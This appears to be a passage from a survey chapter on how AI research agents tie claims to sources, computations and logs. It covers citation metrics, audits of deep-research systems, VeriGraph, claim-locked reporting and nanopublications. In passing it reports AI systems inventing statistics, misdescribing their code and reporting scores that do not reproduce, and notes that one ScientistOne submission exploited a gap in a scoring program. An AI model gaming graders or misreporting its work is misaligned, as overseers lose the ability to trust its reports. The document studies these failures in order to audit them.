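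A correct citation, even an unfaithful one, is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether (b) holds, but a reader tracing how an error got into the report needs a faithful citation.

### Documents, passages and quotations

When a claim links only to a whole document, such as a twelve-page supplier's notice, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. A link to the passage saves that search, and an exact quotation also lets a program check that the words appear in the source.

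Even exact quotations can mislead if they leave out the words around them. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited three open-source deep research systems, two of which copied snippets from web pages word for word. Of those two systems, one had lost needed context in 3.8% of its snippets and the other in 6.4%.

A link can also record how the claim uses the passage. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a small model to give the document, the sentence and one of three relations for each sentence it writes. Claim (b) could have any of the three, depending on the notice:

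- **Quotation:** the claim copies the source's wording or stays very close to it. The notice reads "The new box is 20% thinner than the previous one."
- **Compression:** the claim condenses one or more source sentences. The notice describes the old board, the new board and the 20% reduction over a paragraph.
- **Inference:** the claim states something that follows from the source but isn't written there. The notice gives 5 mm for the old box and 4 mm for the new one, and the reader has to work out the percentage.

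Because this kind of "quotation" allows small changes in wording, a program can't always confirm it with an exact text search.

Finding the right document was much easier than finding the right sentence and naming the relation. GenProve's F1 was 92 when only the document had to match and 51 when the document, sentence and relation all had to match. The second score is harsh because a link to the right sentence with the wrong relation gets no credit.

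The links were least reliable for inferences, where a reader needs the most help. On a scale from 0 to 5, a judge model gave GenProve 4.43 for quotations, 2.45 for compressions and 1.40 for inferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model without this training, got 4.33, 1.09 and 0.19. Some of these differences may come from labelling, because the judge penalised answers that left out a relation found in the reference answer.

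### Counting good and bad links

Suppose the retailer's agent writes a longer report on thin packaging, with ten claims that need a source. Seven of them have citations, and one of those seven has two, so there are eight citations in all. Six of the eight cited passages support their claims, including both passages for the claim with two citations, so five claims have support.

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited sources, out of all claims that need a citation.

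$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{8} = 75\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{5}{10} = 50\%$$

An agent can raise its precision by citing only the easiest claims, but its recall will then suffer.

Hirsch and colleagues use "recall" as above, while Saxena and colleagues use it to mean how many citations from an answer key the model reproduced. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of public search and research systems, uses a related measure called citation thoroughness. The audit finds every pair in which one of the report's listed sources supports one of its statements, then calculates the share of these pairs that the report cites. If the report on packaging has 15 such pairs and cites 6 of them, its thoroughness is 40%. That is less worrying than a recall of 40%, because a claim with one good citation seldom needs more.

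The Auditable Autonomous Research standard, which Rasheed and colleagues propose in the paper on auditable agents described earlier, has four measures. For the same report they come out as follows:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source. Seven of the ten claims have such a path, so coverage is 0.7.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of cited claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim. Six of the eight pairs pass, so soundness is 0.75.
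- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts among the retrieved sources that the report discloses. If the sources disagree on two points and the report mentions one, transparency is 0.5.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim, given the claim, its path and its sources. If five sampled claims take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 minutes, audit effort is 4 minutes.

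For soundness, the formula is

$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\text{number of cited pairs with } v > \tau}{\text{number of cited pairs}}$$

where $v$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source in a pair entails the claim, and $\tau$ is a threshold that depends on the field. This is citation precision with an explicit cut-off. Rasheed and colleagues give an example with a soundness of 0.25, which they explain once as one valid pair out of four and once as one traceable claim out of four. Only the first explanation fits the formula, and the example has only three claims.

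Coverage and soundness can both look acceptable even when half the claims lack support, as is the case here, so recall is worth reporting too. Contradiction transparency counts conflicts only among the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that retrieves five sources on the same side of a dispute has no conflict to disclose. Audit effort takes a lot of work to measure, and Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path instead. But that count makes a claim that draws a sweeping conclusion from one source look easy to check, because its path is short.

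### What the audits found

DeepTRACE put 303 questions to nine public systems and reported results as of late August 2025. For each answer, it built a grid showing which statements cited which sources. A judge model filled in a second grid showing which sources supported which statements. Citation accuracy, equivalent to citation precision, is the share of citations in the first grid that are also marked as support in the second. The table shows results for the five deep research systems.

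| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

In the paper's summary, citation accuracy ranges from 40% to 80%. The 40% figure seems to come from the paper's text, which lists Gemini at 40.3%, but the table lists it at 50.3%.

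The last column should be read with caution. More than half of Perplexity's citations supported their statements, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support from any listed source. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the accurate citations belonged to statements the audit classed as irrelevant to the question. The judge model was also only moderately reliable, correlating at 0.62 with human labels on 100 checks.

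The range of 39% to 77% in *Cited but Not Verified* comes from newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score and GPT-5 Mini the lowest of the models from the three large companies. All of these models cited pages on the right topic at least 80% of the time, so a glance at the page wouldn't reveal most of the failures. Two scoring rules probably make the results look worse. A citation at the end of a passage counts for every uncited sentence before it, even if the model meant it only for the last one. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about.

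Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could search or open a page. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations with factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages stayed on topic throughout. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, which is plausible, but an agent that reads more may also attempt harder claims, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

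Hirsch and colleagues measured recall in the three systems that led the open-source ranking on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks, in May 2026. Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. They also traced each failure to the agent within the system that caused it, and sorted the failures into four types:

- The agent's input doesn't support the sentence (a hallucination).
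- The input supports the sentence, but the supporting part had no citation of its own.
- The input had citations, but the agent dropped them all.
- The agent kept some citations but not enough to support the whole sentence.

Low recall can have different causes. About 11% of the errors in MS-Agent's final reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were citation mistakes, such as citing the system's own internal notes instead of the web page. For TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Typically it invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it. Better citation tracking would fix many of MS-Agent's links, but not invented statistics.

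On a larger set of 50 questions, AI-Q's precision was 87.6% and its recall 64.5%, so its citations were mostly good but many claims lacked adequate ones. Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes. In one, they instructed the report-writing agent not to use information without citations. In the other, they gave it snippets from the sources instead of other agents' notes. Each fix raised recall to about 70%. Precision rose to 91.0% with the instruction and 94.1% with the snippets. The standard errors for recall are three to four points, so the five-point gain is encouraging but not certain.

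Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations in *OpenBioRQ* led to no record, but a citation to a real article can also fail to support the claim, which is harder to spot. In one answer, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy had stayed at about 91% and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the model had named the right trial in its text.

A model can also cite a relevant paper but exaggerate what it covers. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied a given research question. When the models worked from a fixed set of papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper came close to answering the question. When the models rechecked these claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 incorrect ones, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones.

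### Why the rates differ so much

Some published figures are far higher than these. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy in DeepResearch Bench's own 2025 scoring ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The figures can't be read as a trend because the audits differ in systems, questions and scoring rules.

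The choice of checker alone can change the unsupported rate several-fold. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on identical answers and got rates from about 3% to about 18%. The checkers largely agreed on which citations had support, but much less on which ones to flag. On a separate set with human labels, the most lenient checker recognised 90% of the supported claims and the strictest only 25%, so the 18% probably includes many good citations that strict checkers rejected. The 3% is also unreliable, because the most lenient checker missed nearly half of the unsupported claims in the labelled set.

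The measured rate of support also depends on whether whole responses or individual statements are counted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 test of seven models by Wu and co-authors (a different team from the one behind CompareDR). Between 50% and 90% of responses weren't fully supported by their sources, but for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. One unsupported statement is enough to fail a whole response, so counting by response makes long answers look worse.

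### Where a sound link falls short

A passage can support a claim and still be wrong, like the planted research papers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. It can also become outdated. If the supplier later corrects its notice to 12%, the first notice still supports (b) but is no longer current. Hirsch and colleagues check each claim against the text that the system saved when it read the page. This shows what the source contained that day, but not whether it is still accurate.

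An agent can also choose its sources selectively. On debate questions, between 55% and 95% of the answers from the deep research systems in the DeepTRACE audit presented only one side. When asked about the same debate from each side in turn, GPT-5 gave a one-sided answer each time. Every sentence in such an answer could have a sound link, so a checker would have to search the wider literature to find what the answer left out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that audits the full chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

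Synthesis claims cause the most problems because no single passage states them. An agent may leave them uncited for the same reason. In AI-Q, 3.8% of snippets from a single document were faulty, compared with 62.0% of summaries that combined all the documents from a search.

A well-cited synthesis claim can still fail a check that tests each source separately. Suppose a report gives the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* films as 558 minutes and cites one page for each film's running time. The three pages together support the total, but none entails it alone, so all three citations would count as failures under provenance soundness. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by pooling the cited passages before testing for entailment. Pooling wouldn't help with claim (d), because its warrant isn't in any of the sources.

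## How is a claim tied to a computation or to something the agent observed?

A reader can check claim (b) by finding one sentence in the supplier's notice. To check claim (a), the reader has to recompute the 5.2% figure, which takes the data and the code as well as the result. Quoting a few rows of the orders table wouldn't help, because each row records a single order and none contains the figure.

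Some systems link different kinds of claims to different kinds of evidence. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), which turns data into illustrated stories, links each background claim to a web address and each claim drawn from the data to the script and line that produced it.

### Claim (a) in VeriGraph

VeriGraph, the data-analysis agent that Jin and colleagues built, goes further and records the link while the analysis runs. Suppose the orders table lists 4,000 June orders for the product, of which customers returned 160, and 4,500 July orders, of which they returned 234. The agent could build claim (a) like this:

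```python
june_rate = june["returned"].mean()   # 160 / 4000 = 0.040
july_rate = july["returned"].mean()   # 234 / 4500 = 0.052

a1 = bind("Customers returned {r:.1%} of the product's June orders.", r=june_rate)
a2 = bind("Customers returned {r:.1%} of the product's July orders.", r=july_rate)
a3 = bind("The new box came into use on {d}.", d=change_date)

a = infer(
    premises=[a1, a2, a3],
    conclusion="Returns rose from 4.0% in June to 5.2% in July, after the box change of 1 July.",
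    reasoning="July's rate is higher, and the new box came into use on 1 July.",
)
```

VeriGraph compares the program's variables before and after the first two lines run to see which are new, and parses the code to see what each new variable depends on. Here `july_rate` depends on `july`, which an earlier line took from the orders table.

The agent *binds* a sentence to a value by leaving a gap in the sentence, which the program fills with the variable's value. VeriGraph rejects a sentence that has no gap, so the agent can't type "5.2%" into a2 itself.

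The *infer* command accepts only existing claims as premises. It doesn't allow gaps, so the agent has to retype 4.0% and 5.2% in the conclusion and could mistype them. A single *bind* with three gaps would avoid that risk, but then the record would contain no reasoning for "rose" and "after".

Finally, the agent marks the claims that form its answer, and VeriGraph keeps those claims and everything they depend on. A reader who doubts the 5.2% can follow a2 back to `july_rate` and rerun the code up to the point that produced it. VeriGraph stores the input files and the blocks of code in order, but no permanent map of which variable came from which. Jin and colleagues judged such a map too hard to keep accurate, because Python code can change a table in place. VeriGraph also stores the value `july_rate` had at binding. If the reader reruns the code on the current orders table after some late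 returns have come in, the result will differ from the stored value, so the reader can see that the data has changed.

All of this guarantees where a number came from only in a limited sense, because the agent may have typed the value into the program by hand. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the agent decides which of three warehouses to restock first. In the abbreviated log, it types the table's nine figures into its code instead of loading them from a file. If it had typed a stock level of 210 instead of 120, every later link would still have held.

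The agent can also misdescribe a value that *bind* accepts, and Jin and colleagues' longest example contains what looks like a real error of this kind. The agent reports on a set of card payments, and one of its bound claims is that fee rates range from 10% to 99%. *DS-STAR* (2025), another data-analysis agent, worked on the same data and gives the formula for a fee:

$$\text{fee} = \text{fixed amount} + \frac{\text{rate} \times \text{transaction value}}{10{,}000}$$

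A rate of 10 means 0.1% of the transaction, and a rate of 99 means 0.99%. The numbers 10 and 99 are in the fee table, so *bind* accepted them. The agent added the percent signs, which made the fees look a hundred times too high.

### What the grounding rate measures

Jin and colleagues report that 87.61% of the claims in VeriGraph's answers are grounded. The best baseline on this measure, GPT-5.4 running code in an ordinary loop of reasoning and action, scored 78.52%. The 14-point lead also reported in the paper is over Claude Opus 4.5, the baseline with the best task scores.

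To compute the rate, a language model splits each final answer into atomic claims. For each claim, a program picks the most similar pieces of the system's recorded evidence, based on shared numbers, shared words and exact matches. A judge model then decides whether those pieces support the claim.

$$\text{grounding rate} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved evidence supports}}{\text{all claims in the answers}}$$

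The judge's evidence differs between systems. For the baselines, it is the whole transcript of reasoning, code and output. For VeriGraph, it is the set of claims that the agent recorded with *bind* and *infer*, so the judge compares the answer with the same claims the agent used to assemble it. The claim about fee rates would very probably pass, because the recorded evidence for it contains the same mistake.

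The grounding rate can also be high when the answers are poor. When Jin and colleagues left out the training stage that uses complete analyses, the model learned to use the commands but not to solve the problems. Its grounding rate rose to 95.01%, while its overall task score fell from 73.68 to 37.78.

The 9-point lead shows that VeriGraph's answers closely follow a compact record, but it doesn't show that 87.61% of its claims are true or even that they describe the data correctly. The record doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much, though. VeriGraph matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the overall task score (73.68 to 73.22) with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

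### When a model does the computing

Some results come from a model reading text, so there is no code to rerun. For example, the retailer's agent might give a model several hundred customer comments and ask which kind of damage they describe. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) offer a test for such cases in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. They worked with journalists who use a model to extract officers' names from police records. The journalists often reread a whole document to check a name, and one of the documents is 35 pages long.

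Let $L(T, Q)$ be the answer that model $L$ gives to question $Q$ after reading text $T$. A part $P$ of the text counts as verifiable provenance if

$$L(P, Q) \equiv L(T, Q)$$

which means that the model gives an equivalent answer when it reads only $P$. The part is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. A journalist can then read a few sentences instead of 35 pages.

Asking the model to name its sources is less reliable. When Lin and colleagues gave three models only the sentences each had named, the models reproduced their answers in 53% to 74% of cases on average. Deleting sentences one at a time from the full text would find a minimal set that still produces the answer, but on documents averaging 9,000 tokens this took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. Their program, BLIP, first ranks blocks of text by relevance and discards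 those that aren't needed, then removes sentences in growing batches, which reduces the cost to about that of the original question.

However, text that reproduces an answer doesn't always support it. If a user asks a model for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a minimal part of the text that reproduces the answer could be the single number 3. If the user asks when a paper came out, the program may return a reference list entry that contains the right year but describes another paper. If the model's original answer is wrong, the program finds text that reproduces the wrong answer. The method is useful for looking things up and for simple counts, but for a rate like the one in claim (a), it is better to have the model write code.

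### Rebuilding the path from a log

Most agents have no *bind* command, but they do leave logs. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a program that runs beside an unmodified agent, saves its log and builds a graph that leads from a claim back to the work behind it. They tested it on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Only the lowest layer of the graph is a direct record of what happened:

| Part of the graph | What it contains | Where it comes from |
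|---|---|---|
| Trace Records | Messages, tool calls, results and times | Recorded: a program parses the log by fixed rules |
| Evidence Nodes | One unit of work, such as a command with its output, or a file, table or plot | Inferred: a model groups the records |
| Workflow Nodes | A phase of the work, such as inspecting data or validating a result | Inferred by the model |
| Edges | Relations such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports" | Inferred by the model |

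For claim (a), the Trace Records would prove that the agent ran a query and that the output contained 5.2%, but the "supports" edge from that output to the report's sentence would be the model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues say the model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records one click away and call the graph an aid to auditing.

The evidence consists of two case studies. In the first, an agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. Its script failed because an optional software package was missing, and the graph linked the failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the finished plot. In the second, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. In its final message, the agent reported one passing test run. The graph showed that it had tested the main behaviour first, and only later noticed the problem of missing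 nodes, fixed it and added a test for it. A reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour.

Both cases make the approach look useful, but Kim and colleagues didn't count how many inferred edges were wrong, time any reviewers, or test whether the program would build the same graph twice from one log.

Requiring an exact address for every piece of evidence can reduce reliance on the model's interpretation. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that rejects any proposed claim about an agent's work without a valid pointer into the record. For a Python analysis, the verifier retrieves the stored code and output. It checks what it can mechanically and passes the rest to a model.

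*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes letting a link also record which field the agent read, which value it took and what comparison it made. For (a), this would show whether the agent read the column for returns or the column that combines returns and exchanges. The proposal stores each verdict separately from the claim and its evidence. If someone later finds a contradiction, the system adds a new verdict and keeps the old claim in the log.

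### Fixing the results before the writing

In the approaches so far, the agent chooses what to claim and the link follows. The opposite approach is to settle what the results allow and let the model write only around that. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, call this claim-locked reporting. It starts from finished statistical results and has four steps:

1. A claim builder turns the results into a ledger of claims. Each entry has its evidence, its numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the report may state it.
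2. A risk auditor compares each entry with a list of known statistical pitfalls.
3. A policy controller can weaken the permitted wording or forbid the claim, but it can never strengthen the wording.
4. A program prints the numbers and directions from the ledger, and the language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

The main example comes from brain scans of 248 obese and 180 normal-weight people. The analysis found 10,041 pairs of brain regions whose connection differed between the groups, but only 8 remained after adjustment for body mass index. The researchers had used body mass index to define the groups, so the group label explained almost nothing beyond it. A report that gave only the 10,041 would be misleading even though the number is correct. The ledger puts both counts into one claim, permits only cautious wording and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

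In the retailer's case, the ledger could list claim (a) with its two rates, the direction of change (upward) and the permitted wording ("after" but not "because of"). Claim (d) would not enter the ledger, because no result in the analysis establishes a cause.

Fan and colleagues tested whether repeated runs on the same results report the same numbers. They used the Jaccard overlap, which for two runs is

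$$J = \frac{\text{numbers that appear in both reports}}{\text{numbers that appear in either report}}$$

If one run gives 4.0% and 5.2% and the next gives 5.2% and 30%, the overlap is one number out of three, or 33%. On the brain scans, the overlap was 32.3% for free writing and 98.5% for claim-locked reporting. The most informative comparison is between claim-locked reporting and a template that also printed its numbers by program but let the model choose which ones. The template's overlap was 61.1%, which is 37.4 points lower. With only 20 reports per method, the size of that gap is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 15 to 60 points), but the numbers included clearly varied a lot when the model chose them.

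Fan and colleagues warn that a consistent report can still be wrong, or "reproducibly incorrect", so they had people check whether summaries of clinical trials kept the direction of the effect. Of 120 claim-locked summaries, none reversed it and four left it unclear. The template reversed it in 17. Every method was given results that included the correct direction, so these reversals were introduced during the writing. An error in the analysis itself would have appeared in the locked report too.

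The same experiment exposed a weakness in FActScore. One freely written summary stated the opposite of the trial's result but scored a perfect 1.00 because it reused the right numbers. A claim-locked summary that correctly reported a rise from 2.77 to 5.76 scored 0. Claim-locked reporting ranked last of the seven methods on FActScore.

### Science One and its audit

Google's research agent also establishes its evidence before it writes. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presents the agent, which Meng and colleagues call ScientistOne in their paper, as an experimental prototype. It follows a principle called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to have a recorded chain of evidence (completeness) that really supports it (correctness).

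The system first writes a plain summary in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a line in the experiment log, a score file or a reference. A program checks that each tagged item exists and that the main score matches. A model then looks for exaggeration, contradictions and missing comparisons, and another step revises the summary. After this revision, the system writes the paper, checks the draft again because paraphrasing can introduce new errors, and deletes the tags. Readers therefore need the working files to trace a claim in the published paper to its evidence.

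The same team built an audit that works on any system's papers, with or without tags. It reruns the submitted code to see whether the reported score comes back, looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, searches for every reference in academic databases, and compares the described method with the code. Meng and colleagues applied it to 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems:

| System | Scores that came back | Papers that broke task rules | References that don't exist | Methods that match the code |
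|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the second and fourth checks are unfair to AI Scientist v2, because its design didn't suit these tasks. Its failures on the first check are more telling. One of its papers reported a score of 25.39, but the code submitted with the paper scored 22.79. The higher score was a real result from a side experiment on a different version of the code. A link to the log would have led to that result, and only a rerun of the submitted code would have revealed the mismatch.

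For ScientistOne, Meng and colleagues could also check the tags directly. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 matched the log line linked by their tags, and at most four of the other 12 were real errors. The check allowed differences of up to 5%, so "returns rose to 5.4%" would pass against a log line that gave 5.2%. It also compared only the numbers, so it would miss a wrong description like the one in the fee claim.

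ScientistOne misdescribed only one method, but the error was serious. Its paper claimed a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Meng and Pfister's summary for a wider audience uses the same phrase as an example of the competing systems' errors, whereas the full paper attributes the error to ScientistOne. The count of zero broken rules is also lenient, because one ScientistOne submission contained a trick that exploited a gap in the scoring program, and only one of the five judge runs flagged it.

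The results are good evidence that retrieving references and tagging numbers prevents the crudest failures. They show much less about correctness in the sense used in the second part of the principle, because the audit tests whether a reference exists but not whether it supports the sentence, and it doesn't check conclusions. Meng and colleagues leave both checks for later work.

### Screenshots, timestamps and changing pages

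A reader can rerun the query behind claim (a) but can't see the product page as it was on 3 July, so the evidence for claim (c) is whatever the agent saved that day.

*HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that helps people check the work of web agents. It arranges the pages an agent visited in chronological order, briefly describes what the agent did on each and highlights the relevant snippets. If the agent answered from memory without opening a supporting page, the tool has nothing to display, which is a useful warning. But the tool highlights the snippets on the live page, which can change. Suppose the retailer replaced the photograph on 10 July. A reader who followed a live link from (c) a week later would see the new box and might conclude that the agent had made a mistake. The saved screenshot, with its time and page address, would show what was on the page when the agent visited.

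Even a timestamp can mislead, because an agent that asks for a page may get an old copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested this by changing web pages and asking search agents about them before and after. OpenAI's agent began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's agents gave outdated answers for a day or more. On 90 public homepages that change often, 65% of the Anthropic agent's answers came from a copy more than an hour old, and 7% from a copy more than a week old.

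The website's own log proves that OpenAI's system fetched a page at a certain time, but not that the answer used that version. Even after the system had downloaded the new version of a page, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still out of date.

If the retailer's agent had used such a tool instead of opening the page in a browser, its answer on 3 July could have described the page as it was on 30 June. The record for (c) therefore needs to include when the page was copied, as well as when the agent requested it. Anthropic's tool returns the time it fetched each page, so an agent that uses it can save that time with the claim. If a tool doesn't return that time, it is safer to write that on 3 July the agent received a page showing the old box.

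## What came of publishing scientific claims one at a time, as nanopublications?

A record of claim (c) needs the claim, the screenshot it is based on, and details of who made the record and when. In 2010 Groth, Gibson and Velterop proposed that scientists publish their findings in a similar form, which they called a nanopublication. A nanopublication is a machine-readable record of one scientific assertion, with its origin and publication details.

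### What a record contains

A nanopublication has three main parts, and each is a small graph of statements with a subject, a relation and an object. *Representing vaccine misinformation using ontologies* uses the example of trastuzumab, a cancer drug. With invented details for everything but the finding, a record might look like this:

```
ASSERTION
  trastuzumab      treats               breast cancer

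PROVENANCE
  the assertion    was derived from     a trial report published in 2005
  the assertion    was attributed to    the trial's authors

PUBLICATION INFORMATION
  this record      was created on       2 March 2026
  this record      was created by       Maria Lind
  this record      has the licence      CC BY 4.0
```

The provenance gives the source of the finding, and the publication information describes the record itself. A fourth small graph, the head, links the three parts. In a real record, most of these names are web addresses from shared vocabularies, so a program can recognize the same drug in two databases even if one uses a brand name.

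Keeping the two kinds of origin separate helps when a claim has passed through many stages. Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues (2018), in *Nanopublications*, show a record of a hairy woodpecker that ate a bark beetle in a conifer wood in 1962. The provenance points to a paper from 1985, while the publication information points to a bird-diet database from 2017 and the program that converted the entry. A reader who suspects a mistake can check each stage.

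Kuhn and colleagues found terms from PROV, the W3C standard mentioned earlier, in the provenance of 98.95% of nanopublications. Balseiro's *Nanoarguments* summarises these terms, and they fit claim (a) easily. The 5.2% figure is an entity, and the query is the activity that generated it. The query used another entity, the orders table, and the agent associated with it is the retailer's AI system. But PROV has no term for whether a source supports a claim, so "was derived from" can apply even when the source was read carelessly.

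### Detecting changes and correcting mistakes

A nanopublication's identifier contains a hash, a short string that a program computes from the record's entire content. If someone changed "treats" to "prevents" in the record above, its hash would no longer match the one in the identifier. Anyone with a copy can check for this by recomputing the hash, whichever server the copy came from.

The hash doesn't show who published the record or whether its assertion is true. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) describes the current network, which also requires a digital signature. The signature links the record to a cryptographic key, and a separate nanopublication links the key to a person or a program.

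Nobody can correct a nanopublication in place, since any edit would require a new identifier. Instead, the publisher issues a new record that supersedes the old one, or a retraction, which is another nanopublication that points to the record it withdraws. The server marks the old record as invalid but keeps it, so an old citation still leads to exactly what its author saw. If the supplier corrected its notice from 20% to 12%, claim (b) would get a new record and the old one would stay readable. However, the mark is in the server's list and not in the record, so a program that works from a saved copy has to query a server to find out whether the claim still stands.

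### From a format to a network

*Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013) proposed letting authors use a plain English sentence as the assertion, because formal statements could be impractical for most claims. Other people can still cite such a sentence, and programs can group it with similar ones, but programs can't reason from it as they could from a formal statement. *Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications*, a small proof of concept, keeps its assertions formal but uses them to describe an article (its title, date, citations and a comment) rather than suicide rates.

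Storage was another difficulty, because records kept on one database's website can vanish with the site. *Publishing without Publishers* (2014) presented a decentralised network in which many servers hold copies of the records. By 2018 the network had 15 servers in nine countries, Kuhn and colleagues reported, and anyone could publish through it or add a server.

The current version also uses a trust score to limit how much an account can publish. An initial group of members shares a total score of 1.0. Each account keeps a tenth of what it receives and splits the rest among the accounts it endorses, so endorsing a thousand fake accounts only divides the endorser's own share among them. The score measures standing in the community, not whether a particular claim is true.

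None of this needs a central operator, but the network is still small. A Nanodash monitoring page from January 2026 lists 21 nanopub services running on about six distinct servers, with machines in Germany, France and Finland.

### Why micropublications added the evidence

A record can state where a finding came from and still omit the evidence for it. *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) discusses an example from the early nanopublication literature, "mosquitos transmit malaria". The bare statement is enough today because nobody disputes it, but in the late nineteenth century the question was open, and a scientist would have had no reason to believe the statement without data. Most new findings likewise need data to be believed.

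A micropublication therefore records an argument. It has a main claim $c$, a set of elements $\Phi$ (statements, data and methods, including $c$ itself), and a set of links $R$ between them. Every link is either support or challenge:

$$R = R^+ \cup R^-, \qquad R \subseteq \Phi \times \Phi$$

At its smallest, a micropublication is one statement and its attribution. Its support links, $R^+$, can't form a circle, and they all lead eventually to the claim, $c$. The result is close to an argument map, a diagram that shows which claims support or oppose which others. The claim can stay in its author's own words, because published claims are usually hedged and Clark and colleagues didn't want to require formal language.

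The main example Clark and colleagues use is a study which found that the drug rapamycin can slow or block Alzheimer's disease in genetically engineered mice. The claim rests on three others: that rapamycin inhibits mTOR, a protein involved in cell growth; that these mice are a good model of the human disease; and that mice fed the drug regained some of their mental abilities. The study cites other papers for the first two. When they traced the second to the matching claim in the cited paper, they found that it was about a different line of mice. The cited paper barely mentions the line used in the study. The mismatch had been hidden because the study cited the whole paper rather than the specific claim.

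A challenge to any supporting element also counts as a challenge to the main claim. For example, a review of mouse models reported that mice of this type tend to have low body temperatures. They may become hypothermic in the water maze used to test their memory, and hypothermia can cause amnesia. The review didn't address the rapamycin study, so Clark and colleagues show how a third party could record the conflict between the two in a new micropublication.

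For claim (d), a micropublication could link (a), (b) and (c) as support and any contrary finding as a challenge, but it has no separate place for a warrant. Clark and colleagues use a single "supports" relation because, in a large network, "one publication's backing is another's warrant". The record would omit the assumption that nothing else relevant changed in July unless someone thought to add it.

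### Who publishes nanopublications

Kuhn and colleagues counted 10,803,231 nanopublications in 2018. About 94% came from three biomedical databases: DisGeNET, which links genes to diseases (45%), neXtProt, which describes human proteins (37%), and the Human Protein Atlas (12%). The total includes successive releases of the same data, such as four of DisGeNET and 21 of WikiPathways, a smaller collection. The nanopublications listed only 41 distinct creator names or identifiers, some of which belonged to programs.

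The average record had 35 statements, fewer than six of which made up the assertion. A conversion program can easily generate the other 29 or so, but entering them in a form would be a lot of work for a scientist.

The current network is much smaller than the old one. Nanodash's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026) reports roughly 80,000 signed records in mid-2026, with about 11 million older, mostly unsigned ones in an archive. The 80,000 include retractions, endorsements of other accounts and templates for forms as well as scientific findings. Nanodash's answer is also a nanopublication, and its assertion is two paragraphs of English from a list of frequently asked questions.

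A snapshot of one server on 4 May 2026 held 79,672 records from 616 people and programs. Of the records the server could trace to a known key, one bot had signed about 41%, and the ten most active publishers together had signed about 87%. The other 600 or so averaged about 16 records each. By 19 August, Nanopub Registry, a server in Vienna, listed 87,631 records and 694 publishers. The network is probably growing, although servers can differ in which records they accept.

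The format works well for programs. One query can run across databases on genes, drugs and proteins because every record has the same structure. In a test of the current software with artificial data, a cluster of servers answered about 6,900 queries a second, taking 2.3 milliseconds each on average. Researchers have also reused some of the data. Kuhn and colleagues report that several research groups had started using LIDDI, a dataset of interactions between drugs, and had suggested improvements to it.

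Scientists use nanopublications much less. *Search, access, and explore life science nanopublications on the Web*, which presents a search tool for them, describes them as hard to find, rarely cited and little used outside specific circles. It attributes this to a lack of good tools for finding and understanding them. That may be part of the reason, but nanopublications are also hard to write.

### What it takes to write one

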